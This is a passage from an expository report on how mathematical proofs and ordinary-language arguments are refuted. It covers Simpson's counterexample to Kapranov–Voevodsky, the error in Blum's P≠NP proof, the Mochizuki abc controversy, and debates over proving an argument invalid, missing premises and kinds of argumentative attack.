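Step 3 is false as stated, because removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube's network takes away a face but no edges. This is a local counterexample but not a global one, since the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. The proof still works if one removes triangles from the outside in a suitable order. A cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it is a global counterexample. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4 rather than 2. The proof fails for this solid at step 1, because it can't be flattened after one face is removed.

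A global counterexample, an object that refutes the theorem, is less helpful when every stated lemma seems to hold for it. The proof then relies on an assumption that its author never wrote down. Lakatos calls this a hidden lemma, and a critic may have to reconstruct much of the proof to find it.

Local failures can also go unnoticed for years in work that experts use. In his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) describes one in his own paper on motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars from 1993 on, but Voevodsky did not discover that the proof of a key lemma was mistaken until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Nobody could save the lemma as stated, but a weaker one was enough for every application. Voevodsky comments that mathematicians hardly ever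 check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

### Simpson's counterexample: a false theorem with no known mistake

Voevodsky tells a second story, in which the theorem itself was false. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published what they took to be a proof of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's about homotopy types. Roughly, two spaces have the same homotopy type if one can be continuously deformed into the other. Grothendieck's idea was to capture this information in an algebraic structure, an ∞-groupoid, that records the points of a space, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, and so on upwards. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a strict version is enough, in which the laws for composing paths hold exactly. (In looser versions they hold only up to a further deformation.)

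In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, which implies that the theorem is false. The argument has three parts:

1. Kapranov and Voevodsky turn groupoids into spaces by a construction with certain properties, one of which is that it preserves homotopy groups. These groups classify the ways of mapping spheres into a space.
2. Any construction with those properties produces only spaces whose Whitehead brackets are trivial, as *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* summarizes Simpson's result. A Whitehead bracket combines two elements of the homotopy groups into one of higher dimension.
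3. The surface of an ordinary ball has a non-trivial Whitehead bracket. So no strict 3-groupoid corresponds to it, even if one disregards everything above dimension three.

Simpson took care to make the second part general. Clemens Berger's earlier negative result covered only the standard construction. Kapranov and Voevodsky used a different one, so Berger's result did not directly contradict them.

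This is a global counterexample provided by a single familiar space. Unlike the duck countermodel, it persuades only readers who accept a paper-length argument that no groupoid fits. Simpson concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error, but he could not say which step of the earlier one was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had once considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013.

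He gives two reasons for the delay. Simpson had not located a mistake, so it was unclear whether the theorem or the counterexample was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky also had strong reputations by then, so other mathematicians stopped using the theorem without challenging them about it.

A contradiction between two results doesn't by itself show which one to reject. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) gives further evidence against the theorem, with a separate argument that these groupoids fail to capture the same sphere. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) explains that Kapranov and Voevodsky went wrong by underestimating how complicated pasting diagrams can be. Pasting diagrams are arrangements of paths and deformations that can be composed into a single whole.

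Analyzing the pasting diagrams to locate the error can also show which parts of the 1989 proof are reusable, which Simpson's counterexample couldn't do. This is useful because Simpson had conjectured that a nearby statement is true, in which the laws for composing paths stay strict but those for identity arrows (the paths that stay put) become looser. He suspected that the 1989 paper might contain most of what is needed to prove it.

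### Blum's proof: a method that would prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to another case, leads to a false conclusion. The pupil's method of cancelling the 6s in 16/64 proves too much because it also turns 16/61 into 1. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that a being than which nothing greater can be conceived must exist, because otherwise one could conceive of something greater. The monk Gaunilo objected that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Anselm replied that the reasoning applies only to the being he had described. Anyone who accuses an argument of proving too much has to show that its reasoning applies to the second case, and defenders usually dispute that it does.

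On 11 August 2017, Norbert Blum posted *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem* (Blum, 2017), which claimed to prove that P differs from NP. The proof concerns Boolean circuits, which compute a yes-or-no answer with gates for "and", "or" and "not". Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so showing that some problem in NP needs larger ones would prove the claim. Blum used the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points all joined to one another. Alexander Razborov had proved in 1985 that the clique problem has no polynomial-size circuits without "not" gates.

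*On the Edge of Eclipses and P=NP*, a blog post of 17 August 2017, quotes Blum's Theorem 6, which was supposed to remove the restriction on "not" gates. The theorem covers every monotone function. For networks, a function is monotone if adding a line can change the answer from no to yes but never from yes to no. According to the theorem, if a certain approximation method proves a lower bound on the size of a monotone function's circuits without "not" gates, it proves the same bound for circuits that have them.

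The post raised the possibility that so general a theorem was "self-defeating", and readers had a specific function in mind. Éva Tardos had described it in 1988. The refutation goes like this:

1. Razborov's method tests a function on two families of networks. In one, the network is a single group of k mutually joined points with no other lines. In the other, the points fall into k − 1 groups, and lines join all points in different groups but none in the same group. The clique function answers yes to the first family. It answers no to the second, because any k points must include two from the same group.
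2. Tardos's function is monotone and gives the same answers on both families. The method therefore proves that it needs exponentially large circuits if they have no "not" gates.
3. By Theorem 6, it would need exponentially large circuits even with "not" gates.
4. But it has polynomial-size circuits with "not" gates, because an efficient algorithm computes it.

The algorithm approximates and rounds the Lovász theta function. A suitable version of this function has a value between the size of the largest clique and the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. *NOT So Powerful* (2017) explained the objection at the end of August but named the wrong quantity, one that nobody knows how to approximate efficiently. Readers corrected this, and the objection still held.

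Tardos's function is a global counterexample to Theorem 6 but only a local one to Blum's proof as a whole. It shows that the method is unsound but has no bearing on whether P differs from NP. By 22 August the blog described the objection as verified. On 30 August Blum withdrew the paper with the comment "The proof is wrong", adding that he needed time to work out the precise mistake.

Blum explained the error in his proof on 11 October, in *The mistake in “A Solution of the P versus NP Problem”* (Blum, 2017). His method replaces formulas with simpler ones and limits the number of test inputs on which each replacement causes an error. One kind of replacement turns a long list of alternatives, such as "x or y or z", into "true". In a circuit without "not" gates, this can cause an error only on inputs that make all the alternatives false, because otherwise the list was already true. This reasoning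 fails for Blum's formulas because he had first removed the negated letters from them. A term that contains x may have come from one containing both x and "not x", which his procedure deletes as contradictory. The replacement can then cause an error even on an input that makes x true, so the limit on errors is no longer proved.

A commenter on the blog had also tried to locate the mistake, on 18 August. He placed it in another part of the proof of Theorem 6 and thought that the replacements caused no more errors than before, whereas Blum traced the mistake to the limit on those errors. Both men accepted that Tardos's function refutes the proof, which they could see without the right diagnosis. Blum needed a diagnosis to decide what he could keep. He still considers his Theorem 5 correct, and he concluded that stripping out negated letters does not help to prove lower bounds for circuits with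 "not" gates.

Another objection in the original post was much weaker. Blum's proof seemed to gather information about a function gate by gate. The bloggers pointed out that a circuit can scramble the function with random data and unscramble it only at the last gate, so it was hard to see what the earlier gates could reveal. They called this an issue to think about and not a flaw, which was right because they had not identified a step in the proof that their circuit would break.

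### Mochizuki's proof: a disputed step and no counterexample

The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture has lasted far longer, partly because critics have nothing like Tardos's function. The conjecture concerns equations a + b = c in positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. If that product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, the conjecture says, c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases. In 1 + 8 = 9, for instance, the primes are 2 and 3, and 9 is greater than their product, 6. Because the conjecture allows finitely many exceptions for each power, a single equation can't refute it. A critic would have to prove that there are infinitely many for some power, and hardly anyone expects that.

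Mochizuki announced the proof in 2012, using his own framework, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to one step, the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 in the third of his four papers. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki and shares their concerns, explains the objection in the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. The theory uses different labels to separate copies of objects that would contradict each other if they were identified. Boyd compares this to running the two sides of a faulty line of code on separate computers, so that no error message appears. Scholze and Stix in effect run both sides on one computer, where the contradiction shows up immediately.

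The objection therefore depends on whether the critics' simplified version is faithful to the original. Mochizuki says it isn't, because it leaves out the algorithms the theory depends on. Blum's own theorem guaranteed that his method carried over to Tardos's function. Mochizuki's critics instead have to argue that erasing the labels changes nothing essential, which he disputes.

Other experts disagree about the step. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, calls every assertion of the critics mathematically false. He also calls Mochizuki's proof incomplete and says his own work supplies what is missing. According to Peter Woit, who runs the blog on which Boyd commented, both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi. Refereeing did not settle the matter either. *Latest on abc* reports that in April 2020 it was announced that the proof would appear in a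 journal of Mochizuki's own institute, with Mochizuki as the journal's chief editor. Scholze said his judgment had not changed. Most of the field still regards the conjecture as open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*.

Two groups are trying to write the step in Lean. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, sets out a five-stage plan, and in April 2026 his group was early in the first stage, which covers the disputed derivation. He splits the derivation in two with an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", and says that skeletal code for the second half already records its logic in a form that nobody can deny. The code was not yet ready for release, and he concedes that its value for communication depends on how well the reader understands the theory, which should not be true of a certificate. Even a finished first stage would show only that the corollary follows from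 the theorem, whose proof belongs to the second stage.

The other effort is Project LANA, which ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) presented on 31 March as a collaboration with researchers in Utrecht and Alberta. Its interim report followed on 17 July, and ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes it. Many members still could not follow the derivation of Corollary 3.12. They say the IUT papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same volume are "tautologically equivalent", or how to pick the output that matches the input from an algorithm's several possible outputs. The project suspends judgment on whether the derivation has a real gap or its members have failed to understand it.

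In this report's terms, that verdict is inconclusive. The critics have named a step and given reasons that persuaded most specialists it is bad, but they have not produced a flaw witness that a checker could confirm without first deciding whose description of the theory is right.

Lean could end the dispute in Mochizuki's favour more easily than against him. The mathematician Timothy Chow, commenting on the same post as Boyd, notes that a complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would settle the main question at once. If attempts to formalize the proof fail, a defender can blame the people who made them or the software. Chow concludes that formal methods can disprove a claimed theorem but can never show that someone who claims to have a proof is bluffing.

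If Mochizuki's code specifies exactly which properties the corollary is supposed to follow from, a critic could look for other objects that have those properties but violate the conclusion. Such objects would form a countermodel to the step as written, even if the abc conjecture is true.

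## Why an ordinary-language argument is hard to prove invalid

Deductions and countermodels, which logicians have used since Aristotle according to *Boole's criteria for validity and invalidity* (1980), work directly on formulas. With an argument in English, someone first has to put it into symbols, and there is usually more than one way to do that. Consider this argument:

1. If it is raining, then it is raining and cold. (premise)
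2. It is raining and cold. (premise)
3. So it is raining.

Let p stand for "it is raining" and q for "it is raining and cold". The argument then has the form "if p then q; q; so p". Logicians call this form affirming the consequent, and the faulty alarm argument has it too. The form is invalid because, for other choices of p and q, p can be false while q is true.

The argument is still valid, because it can't be raining and cold without raining. To show this in symbols, let r stand for "it is cold" and write line 2 as "p and r". The form is now "if p then (p and r); p and r; so p", and the conclusion follows from line 2 alone. The coarser form is invalid because it allows p to be false while q is true. In this argument, that would require it to be raining and cold without raining, which is impossible.

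The argument has both forms. One valid form is enough to make an argument valid, because a valid form stays valid whatever we substitute for its letters. An invalid form can become valid through substitution, as it did here when "p and r" replaced q. This is why Łukasiewicz's rule of reverse substitution works in only one direction.

### The asymmetry thesis

James Oliver drew attention to this problem in the journal *Mind* in 1967, and Gerald Massey developed it independently in papers from 1975 and 1981. Finocchiaro reconstructs their reasoning in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*. Oliver's example was "If something is red, everything is red; everything is red; therefore, something is red", which affirms the consequent yet is valid.

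An argument is formally valid if and only if it has some valid form, so it is formally invalid if and only if it has no valid form. Having an invalid form is not enough, because every argument with two premises, including valid ones, has the invalid form "P; Q; so R", as Read (1994) points out in *Formal and Material Consequence*. Oliver's target was the tempting inference that an argument is formally invalid if and only if it has some invalid form. Finocchiaro compares this to reasoning that, since a person is a doctor if and only if they have a doctoral degree, a person is a non-doctor if and only if they have a non-doctoral degree. That conclusion is false, since most doctors also have a bachelor's degree.

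Massey argued that a critic can't prove an argument invalid by checking all its forms, because logicians keep finding new forms and nobody has a complete list. One of his examples is "John took a walk by the river; so John took a walk". The argument is clearly valid, but the obvious translation into first-order logic uses one predicate for taking a walk by the river and another for taking a walk, which gives the invalid form "John is F; so John is G". In the 1960s Donald Davidson proposed treating the premise as a statement about an event: some event was a walk, John took it, and it happened by the river. Leaving out the river gives the conclusion, so the argument does have a valid form, but a critic who had tried every form known in 1960 would have wrongly judged it invalid.

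According to Botting (2014) in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, one valid form is enough to show that an argument is valid, but showing that it is invalid requires checking every translation into every logic, including those nobody has devised yet, and knowing that the list is complete. This problem is separate from the undecidability of first-order logic. Both forms of the raining argument belong to propositional logic, where a program can decide whether any given form is valid but not whether it is the right one to test.

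Massey concluded that logic can prove arguments valid but has no comparable way of proving them invalid. Ermanno Bencivenga later named this the asymmetry thesis. In 1975 Massey presented it as a claim about the state of logic at the time, and he hoped that a future theory uniting logic with grammar would determine the correct translation of each argument.

Not everyone accepts the examples. García, in *Are there valid instances of the fallacy of affirmation of the consequent?*, discusses Massey's version of Oliver's argument, which has "created by God" in place of "red", and calls it a sham because its first premise is superfluous. Line 1 of the raining argument is superfluous too, as is the conditional premise of every valid argument of this form, at least if "if" has its usual truth-table meaning. Whenever q is true, "if p then q" is also true, so the conditional adds nothing to q, and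 the argument is valid only if q implies p by itself.

García can reasonably reserve the name of the fallacy for arguments that depend on the conditional, but a critic can't identify those arguments from their form alone. The critic must first check whether q implies p in some way that the form doesn't show. García also maintains that every instance of an invalid form is invalid, which would make every argument with two premises invalid.

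### True premises and a false conclusion

Massey allowed one way to prove an argument invalid, which is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion is false. He called this the "trivial logic-indifferent method", since it requires knowing the facts but no logical theory. It works whatever forms the argument has, because no valid form leads from truths to a falsehood. The earlier argument about pets, birds and mammals fails this test.

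The method rarely helps, because a bad argument can easily have a false premise or a true conclusion. The duck argument has a true conclusion. So does this argument, which Massey used himself:

- If Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital, then Pittsburgh isn't.
- Pittsburgh isn't Pennsylvania's capital.
- So Harrisburg is.

In many disputes, people disagree about whether the conclusion is true. A critic who could show that it was false would already have settled the dispute.

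The critic also cannot get round the restriction by offering a parallel argument on another subject. The pets argument has true premises and a false conclusion, and it shares a form with the argument about ducks, but it is a different argument. Oliver objected to this technique for the same reason that he objected to arguing from invalid forms. Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, points out that every argument has the form "Something, therefore something", which it shares with "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain". If sharing a form with a bad argument made an argument bad, every argument would be bad.

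The pets argument can still count against the duck argument, but only if the two are alike in everything that matters to validity. Finocchiaro considers requiring that two arguments share all their forms, but this brings back the problem of the incomplete list. He eventually treats the technique as ordinary reasoning by analogy, where people weigh the similarities against the differences. Such reasoning can be persuasive, but it gives a checker much weaker grounds for judging an argument invalid than a countermodel gives for a formula.

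### Describing a situation in which the argument fails

In 1981 Massey wrote that, apart from the trivial method, "there is no method whatsoever of establishing invalidity that has theoretical legitimacy". He added that a single counter-instance would prove him wrong. Krabbe's *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?* supplies one for the Harrisburg argument. Suppose Philadelphia were the only capital of Pennsylvania. Pittsburgh would then not be the capital, so both premises would be true. Harrisburg wouldn't be the capital either, so the conclusion would be false. Philadelphia was the capital until 1799, so this situation is easy to imagine, and its possibility makes the argument invalid.

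This deals with undiscovered forms. Any logic that gave the Harrisburg argument a valid form would be defective, because it would lead from truths to a falsehood in the Philadelphia case. One situation therefore rules out every valid form at once, much as a countermodel to a formula rules out every derivation of it. Krabbe points out that Massey's method is the special case in which the critic describes the actual world.

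Read uses the argument "All cats are animals; some animals have tails; so some cats have tails" to compare the two ways of producing a counterexample, changing the subject and describing a circumstance. Replacing "have tails" with "are dogs" shows that the argument's obvious form is invalid, but does not show that the argument itself is invalid. To show this, Read describes a world where the only cats are tailless Manx cats but dogs still have tails.

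The two procedures give different results for arguments that depend on the meaning of particular words. "Iain is a bachelor; so Iain is unmarried" has the form "Iain is F; so Iain is G", and a critic can easily find words for F and G that make the premise true and the conclusion false. But the argument is valid, because there is no possible situation in which Iain is a married bachelor. Read calls such arguments materially valid, as opposed to formally valid. Krabbe has a similar example, in which someone argues that both parents are coming if it doesn't rain, and that it doesn't rain, so the father is coming. Replacing each of the three statements with a single letter gives an invalid form. But a situation that showed the argument itself to be invalid would be one in which both parents are coming and the father isn't.

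Krabbe's method depends on agreement about what is possible. Massey could reply that the premises and the denial of the conclusion are consistent exactly when the argument is invalid, so the critic has only restated the problem. Krabbe answers that the critic can describe the situation in a few simple sentences that are obviously consistent, then derive from them that the premises are true and the conclusion false. This leaves the checker less to judge, and nothing to dispute in the Pennsylvania example.

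The countermodel to the duck argument contains ducks that are mammals, and an opponent might well object that no mammal could be a duck, whatever it looked like. If being a bird is part of what it is to be a duck, then "no birds are mammals" is enough to imply that no ducks are, and the argument is materially valid. Philosophers disagree about whether truths of this kind hold in every possible situation. A cautious critic would claim only that the form "some A are B; no B are C; so no A are C" doesn't make the argument valid. Krabbe accepts that ideas about what is possible depend on context and have changed over history.

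### Whether a form leaves anything out

According to Finocchiaro, Thomas McKay replied to Massey in 1984 that a critic can infer that an argument is invalid from its invalid form if the form "represents all details likely to be relevant to the validity of the argument".

This standard gives sensible results. The form "if p then q; q; so p" isn't enough to show that the raining argument is invalid, because it leaves out the fact that q contains p. The same form is good grounds for calling the alarm argument invalid, because no finer analysis could show that "the door is locked" contains "the alarm is set".

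Oliver had rejected a stricter version, which requires the form to display as much logical detail as possible. He objected that no formal method can show that a form does so. Botting agrees, and notes that a valid form doesn't need this guarantee. If a faithful translation is valid, it evidently contains enough detail. An invalid translation may contain enough or too little, and the checker can't tell which from the form.

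How serious this problem is depends on how well people understand arguments before they put them into symbols. Govier (1987), in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, objects that people knew before Davidson that "John took a walk by the river" implies "John took a walk", and knew that the logic of the time couldn't express why. On this view, a competent critic in 1960 would have noticed that "by the river" mattered and that the translation had lost it. This is a fair defence of McKay's standard, but it relies on the critic's understanding of the argument, which a checker can't inspect.

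Rolf George thought that this grasp could sometimes be certain. In John 8:47, Jesus says that "he that is of God heareth God's words" and that his listeners do not hear them, because they are not of God. George thought the argument plainly had the form "if you are of God, you hear; you are not of God; so you do not hear". This is denying the antecedent, another invalid form, and he found it inconceivable that a clever translation would reveal a valid one.

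Govier accepts the verdict but shows that it depends on where the word "therefore" appears. If a reader took "you are not of God" as the conclusion and "you do not hear" as a premise, the argument would be valid. The parties have to agree on which sentence is the conclusion before a critic can ask whether a form is detailed enough.

McKay's standard therefore supports a reasonable judgment, which later analysis may overturn. It doesn't produce a certificate, because a checker who has only the argument and the form cannot confirm that nothing relevant is missing.

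### Forms that do make an argument invalid

Some argument forms have only invalid instances, contrary to the literal claim Massey used to defend his thesis, that no form anyone could specify makes its instances invalid. In 1989, Gary Iseminger gave the example "p or not p; so q and not q". Every argument of this form is invalid because the premise is true and the conclusion is false, whatever p and q stand for. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, notes that Oliver had already made the point in 1967. Such a form is of little help to someone criticizing an argument, since hardly anyone argues from a triviality to an outright contradiction.

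Bowles adds forms that are closer to ordinary reasoning, such as "Most xs are ys; so this x is a y". An example is "Most logic papers are too long; so this logic paper is too long". According to Bowles, the premise makes the conclusion probable but not certain, so the argument is invalid. Replacing "most" with "few" makes the conclusion improbable, and replacing it with "no" makes the conclusion contradict the premise.

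Some arguments of these forms are valid. For example, "Most logic papers are nonpapers; so this logic paper is a nonpaper" is valid because its premise cannot be true. Bowles therefore says only that a form makes its "standard instances" invalid, meaning those without countervailing features, such as a premise that cannot be true or a conclusion that cannot be false.

A footnote describes a more troublesome exception, which Bowles adapts from Lawrence Powers. Suppose most swans have a colour that belongs both to most swans and to this swan. It follows that this swan has such a colour. The argument has the "most" form and is valid, even though its premise is not impossible and its conclusion is not necessary. Bowles admits not knowing how many other countervailing features there are.

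This admission grants most of what Massey's argument needs. To prove from its form that the argument about logic papers is invalid, a critic would have to show that it is a standard instance, which means ruling out every feature that could make it valid, including those nobody has thought of. Bowles's account may well explain why the argument is invalid, but a critic who wants to prove that it is would do better to describe a case in which nine of ten logic papers are too long and the tenth, this one, is not.

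### Proofs of validity depend on translation too

Finocchiaro also disputes the thesis by arguing that proofs of validity are less formal than Massey suggests, partly because someone has to find them. Suppose that no teacher is married to a student, that every teacher is married to a teacher, and that marriage always goes both ways. It follows that no teacher is a student, because if a teacher were also a student, the teacher married to that person would be married to a student. Few people would see this at once. Botting replies that the difficulty of finding a proof has no bearing on the asymmetry. This seems right, because once somebody has found the proof, a checker can confirm it and has nothing more to do.

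Finocchiaro's other reason is stronger. "Sam and Sue are doctors; so Sue is a doctor" has the valid form "p and q; so q" only if the premise means that Sam is a doctor and Sue is a doctor, which it does. "Tom and Dick weigh 200 kilograms" has the same grammar but normally gives their combined weight, so translating it the same way would "prove" that Dick weighs 200 kilograms. Massey, who gave both examples, conceded that translation relies on intuitions about what sentences mean. A derivation shows that the translated argument is valid, but someone still has to judge whether the translation matches the English.

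Attempts to replace that judgment with explicit criteria have met objections. In *The Problem of Validity Proofs*, Lampert and Baumgartner argue that two published accounts of how to formalize arguments do not reliably identify even the valid ones. In an earlier article, *Adequate Formalization*, they conclude that logic can clarify the structure of informal reasoning but cannot be used to judge whether it is valid. Georg Brun, who proposed one of the two accounts, responds in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument* that, in their counterexample, they ignore his requirement that formalization be systematic. In *Logical Forms*, Brun (2023) tries to explain why one valid formalization should be enough when the same argument also has invalid ones. He suggests that adequate formalizations form a hierarchy, from less to more specific. In the raining argument, "p and r" is a more specific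 formalization of line 2 than q.

Finocchiaro concludes that the asymmetry disappears because both verdicts require informal judgment, but the judgments are of different kinds. To accept the proof about Sue, a checker has to agree that a particular translation is faithful, which anyone who understands both versions can decide by comparing them. Accepting a proof of invalidity that rests on a form requires agreeing that no better translation exists in any logic.

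A narrower version of the thesis therefore survives. A faithful translation with a valid form proves that an argument is valid, but one with an invalid form doesn't prove that it is invalid, except in degenerate cases like Iseminger's. No formal method covers every invalid argument in ordinary language. But Massey was wrong to claim that a critic can legitimately prove invalidity only by showing that the premises are actually true and the conclusion actually false. A critic can also describe a situation in which the premises would be true and the conclusion false, as long as the parties agree that it is possible. According to Finocchiaro, Massey seems to have moved away from the original thesis by 1987. He then argued that the indeterminacy of translation affects both valid and invalid arguments, but unequally.

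### An invalid form as evidence

Botting accepts that "this argument has an invalid form; so it is invalid" is not itself a valid argument. But he denies that this makes it a bad one, because evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose a critic believes an argument's conclusion is false. Then a premise is false, the argument is invalid, or both, and the critic starts with some estimate of how likely each explanation is. Botting says that if the critic then discovers that the argument has an invalid form, invalidity becomes more probable and a false premise less probable.

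Every argument has the form "p; so q", so having that form is no evidence that an argument is invalid. A finding supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and this form is equally likely in valid and invalid arguments. Botting goes too far when he calls the form weak evidence of invalidity, because this contradicts the rules of probability he relies on.

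Failure to find a *valid* form for an argument can be evidence that the argument is invalid, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose a critic examines 200 arguments, half of them invalid, and would find a valid form for 95 of the 100 valid ones. The critic then finds no valid form for 105 arguments, of which 100 are invalid, so each of the 105 is about 95% likely to be invalid. A less skilled critic, who would find a valid form for only 20 of the valid arguments, finds none for 180, and each of those is only 56% likely to be invalid. In practice nobody knows these rates, and Botting calls the strength of such evidence very difficult to assess. But the example shows why an invalid form from an expert who has looked hard for a valid one is stronger evidence than the same form from a beginner.

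One of Botting's examples is "Roses are red; so Einstein was a genius". He considers its invalid form strong evidence that the argument is invalid, because it is hard to see what other form the argument could have. He adds that one can conceive of a world where roses are red and Einstein was not a genius. That world is a counterexample of Krabbe's kind, and it proves the argument invalid without relying on its form.

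### Asking the arguer what the argument depends on

Krabbe suggests a way to make formal criticism more decisive when the arguer is available to answer questions. In his model, Wilma gives an argument and Bruce objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. Wilma may reply that she never meant the argument to be deductive, in which case she may have to restate her conclusion with a word like "probably". If she stands by it as deductive, Bruce has to convince her that it is invalid. He can describe a counterexample, draw an analogy, or offer a formal paraphrase that captures the "gist" of the argument, Krabbe's term for the ground on which Wilma takes it to be valid.

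Suppose Wilma has given the alarm argument. Bruce asks how she gets from "the door is locked" to "the alarm is set", and she answers that the door is locked if the alarm is set. She has now accepted "if p then q; q; so p" as the gist of her argument. Bruce needs only a falsifying assignment for that form, and doesn't have to consider every logic that anyone might devise, because he is criticizing the reasoning Wilma says she used.

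Such a concession does not prove the argument invalid. If Wilma had given the raining argument with the same explanation, Bruce could have shown that she made the same bad step, even though her conclusion does follow from her premises. Botting insists on this distinction between an argument and the reasoning someone uses to get from its premises to its conclusion.

Wilma can also reject every paraphrase Bruce proposes. Krabbe says a critic may be able to pin an opponent down to a formal fallacy, "but only if she lets us". Wilma can instead say that the paraphrase omits a premise she thought too obvious to mention, for instance that nobody ever locks the door without setting the alarm.

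## Missing premises, named fallacies and the burden of proof

If Wilma adds the premise that nobody ever locks the door without setting the alarm, her argument becomes valid. The door is locked, so by the new premise the alarm is set. Bruce no longer has a bad step to criticize and can only dispute the premise, for instance by recalling a day when someone locked the door and forgot the alarm.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, because it would be tedious to state everything the listener already knows. Krabbe gives the example "it's raining, so we won't go out". People can go out in the rain, so the argument is invalid as it stands, but any listener will supply the premise that the speaker's group stays in when it rains. A critic who ignored that premise would be refuting an argument nobody meant. Michael Scriven, whose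 advice *A New Approach to Charity* discusses, gave critics a practical reason to choose the reading with the most force, which is that an arguer can easily repair a weaker one.

### When charity goes too far

Govier (2018), in *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, explains in the chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* why a critic can't supply whatever premise an argument needs. Adding "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid by modus ponens. Govier calls this premise the associated conditional. Here it is at work on Botting's example from the previous section:

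- Roses are red.
- If roses are red, then Einstein was a genius.
- So Einstein was a genius.

The second premise is true on the truth-table meaning of "if", simply because Einstein was a genius. The argument is now sound, but a fact about roses is still no reason to think Einstein was a genius.

In a textbook that Govier discusses, Stephen Thomas tells students to add premises until an argument is valid and then check whether the premises are true. By this standard, an argument with true stated premises fails only if every set of added premises that would make it valid includes a false one. Govier objects that a critic could never check every set, because there are indefinitely many. The standard is also too lenient, because no argument with true stated premises and a true conclusion could fail it. The conditional "if the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true" would also be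 true, and adding it would make the argument valid.

Govier proposes never counting the associated conditional as a missing premise. To judge whether it is acceptable, a critic has to decide whether the premises support the conclusion, which was the original question. Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise gives another reason. The Tortoise accepts "A and B" and "if A and B, then Z", but won't accept Z until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if both of these are true then so is Z. When Achilles does, the Tortoise asks for another of the same kind, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to use a rule without first stating it as a premise.

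A more general premise avoids the redundancy but may misrepresent the arguer. Garrett Hardin argued that it would not be shocking to sterilize a woman after her twentieth child, and that one could therefore lower the number far enough to control the population. A critic could add the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially important one. This premise is easy to refute, but Hardin never stated it and may not have believed it.

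Govier therefore recommends moderate charity. If the wording, the context and what is known of the arguer support several readings equally, the critic should choose the one that makes the argument most plausible. Under strong charity, the critic chooses that reading even when the evidence is against it, and so turns other people's arguments into the critic's own. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, instead attributes the trouble to an ambiguity about whom the argument should look strong to. If Bruce is interpreting Wilma's argument, he might look for a premise that convinces him or for the one that convinces her. The premise that convinces him may not be her reason at all, but if he looks only for hers, he may understand her without taking her seriously. Stevens recommends doing both, usually by working out Wilma's reason first and then asking what could make it a reason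 for Bruce.

This is good advice for a conversation, where Wilma can confirm that a premise belongs to her argument by accepting it as hers. It doesn't give a checker a way to confirm this from the text alone.

### Attacking a premise, an inference or a conclusion

Many good arguments are not meant to be valid. Suppose a burglar reasons that the alarm is set, that a house with its alarm set is normally empty, and that this house is therefore empty. The inference is defeasible, meaning that it gives a reason for the conclusion that further information can override. An accomplice could attack it in three ways:

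- *Undermining* attacks a premise. "The light on the panel is off, so the alarm isn't set."
- *Undercutting* attacks the inference. "A timer sets that alarm at ten every night, whether or not anyone is home."
- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion. "I can see someone in the kitchen."

If the accomplice is right about the panel or the timer, the burglar has lost a reason to think the house is empty, but it may still be empty. If someone is in the kitchen, the house isn't empty, but the burglar hasn't learned what was wrong with the reasoning. Simpson's counterexample likewise didn't show Voevodsky what was wrong with his reasoning.

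One fact can support two attacks on an argument. *Argumentation theory* (Vesic and Doder, 2024) includes an exercise with the argument that an animal flies because it is a bird, when the animal is in fact a penguin. This fact rebuts the conclusion, since penguins don't fly, and also undercuts the inference, since the rule that birds fly doesn't apply to penguins.

Adding a missing premise can change which kind of attack is available. If the burglar's argument includes the premise that a house with its alarm set is *always* empty, the argument is valid and its inference can't be undercut. The accomplice's remark about the timer is then an objection to the new premise. The accomplice's point is the same either way, so critics who disagree about whether an argument has a bad inference or a bad premise may only be disagreeing about how to write the argument down.

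*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents LARA, a language designed for AI research agents, in which each attack on an argument must name its exact target. An argument in LARA is a tree whose leaves are pieces of evidence or assumptions, and each point where branches meet is one use of an inference rule. An undermining attack targets a leaf and must argue for something that the rules list as contrary to it. An undercutting attack targets one use of a defeasible rule and must argue for an exception that the rule declares. A rebutting attack targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule and must argue for a declared contrary. Attackers cannot undercut or rebut a strict step, such as arithmetic, but they can still defeat the argument by attacking one of the step's premises.

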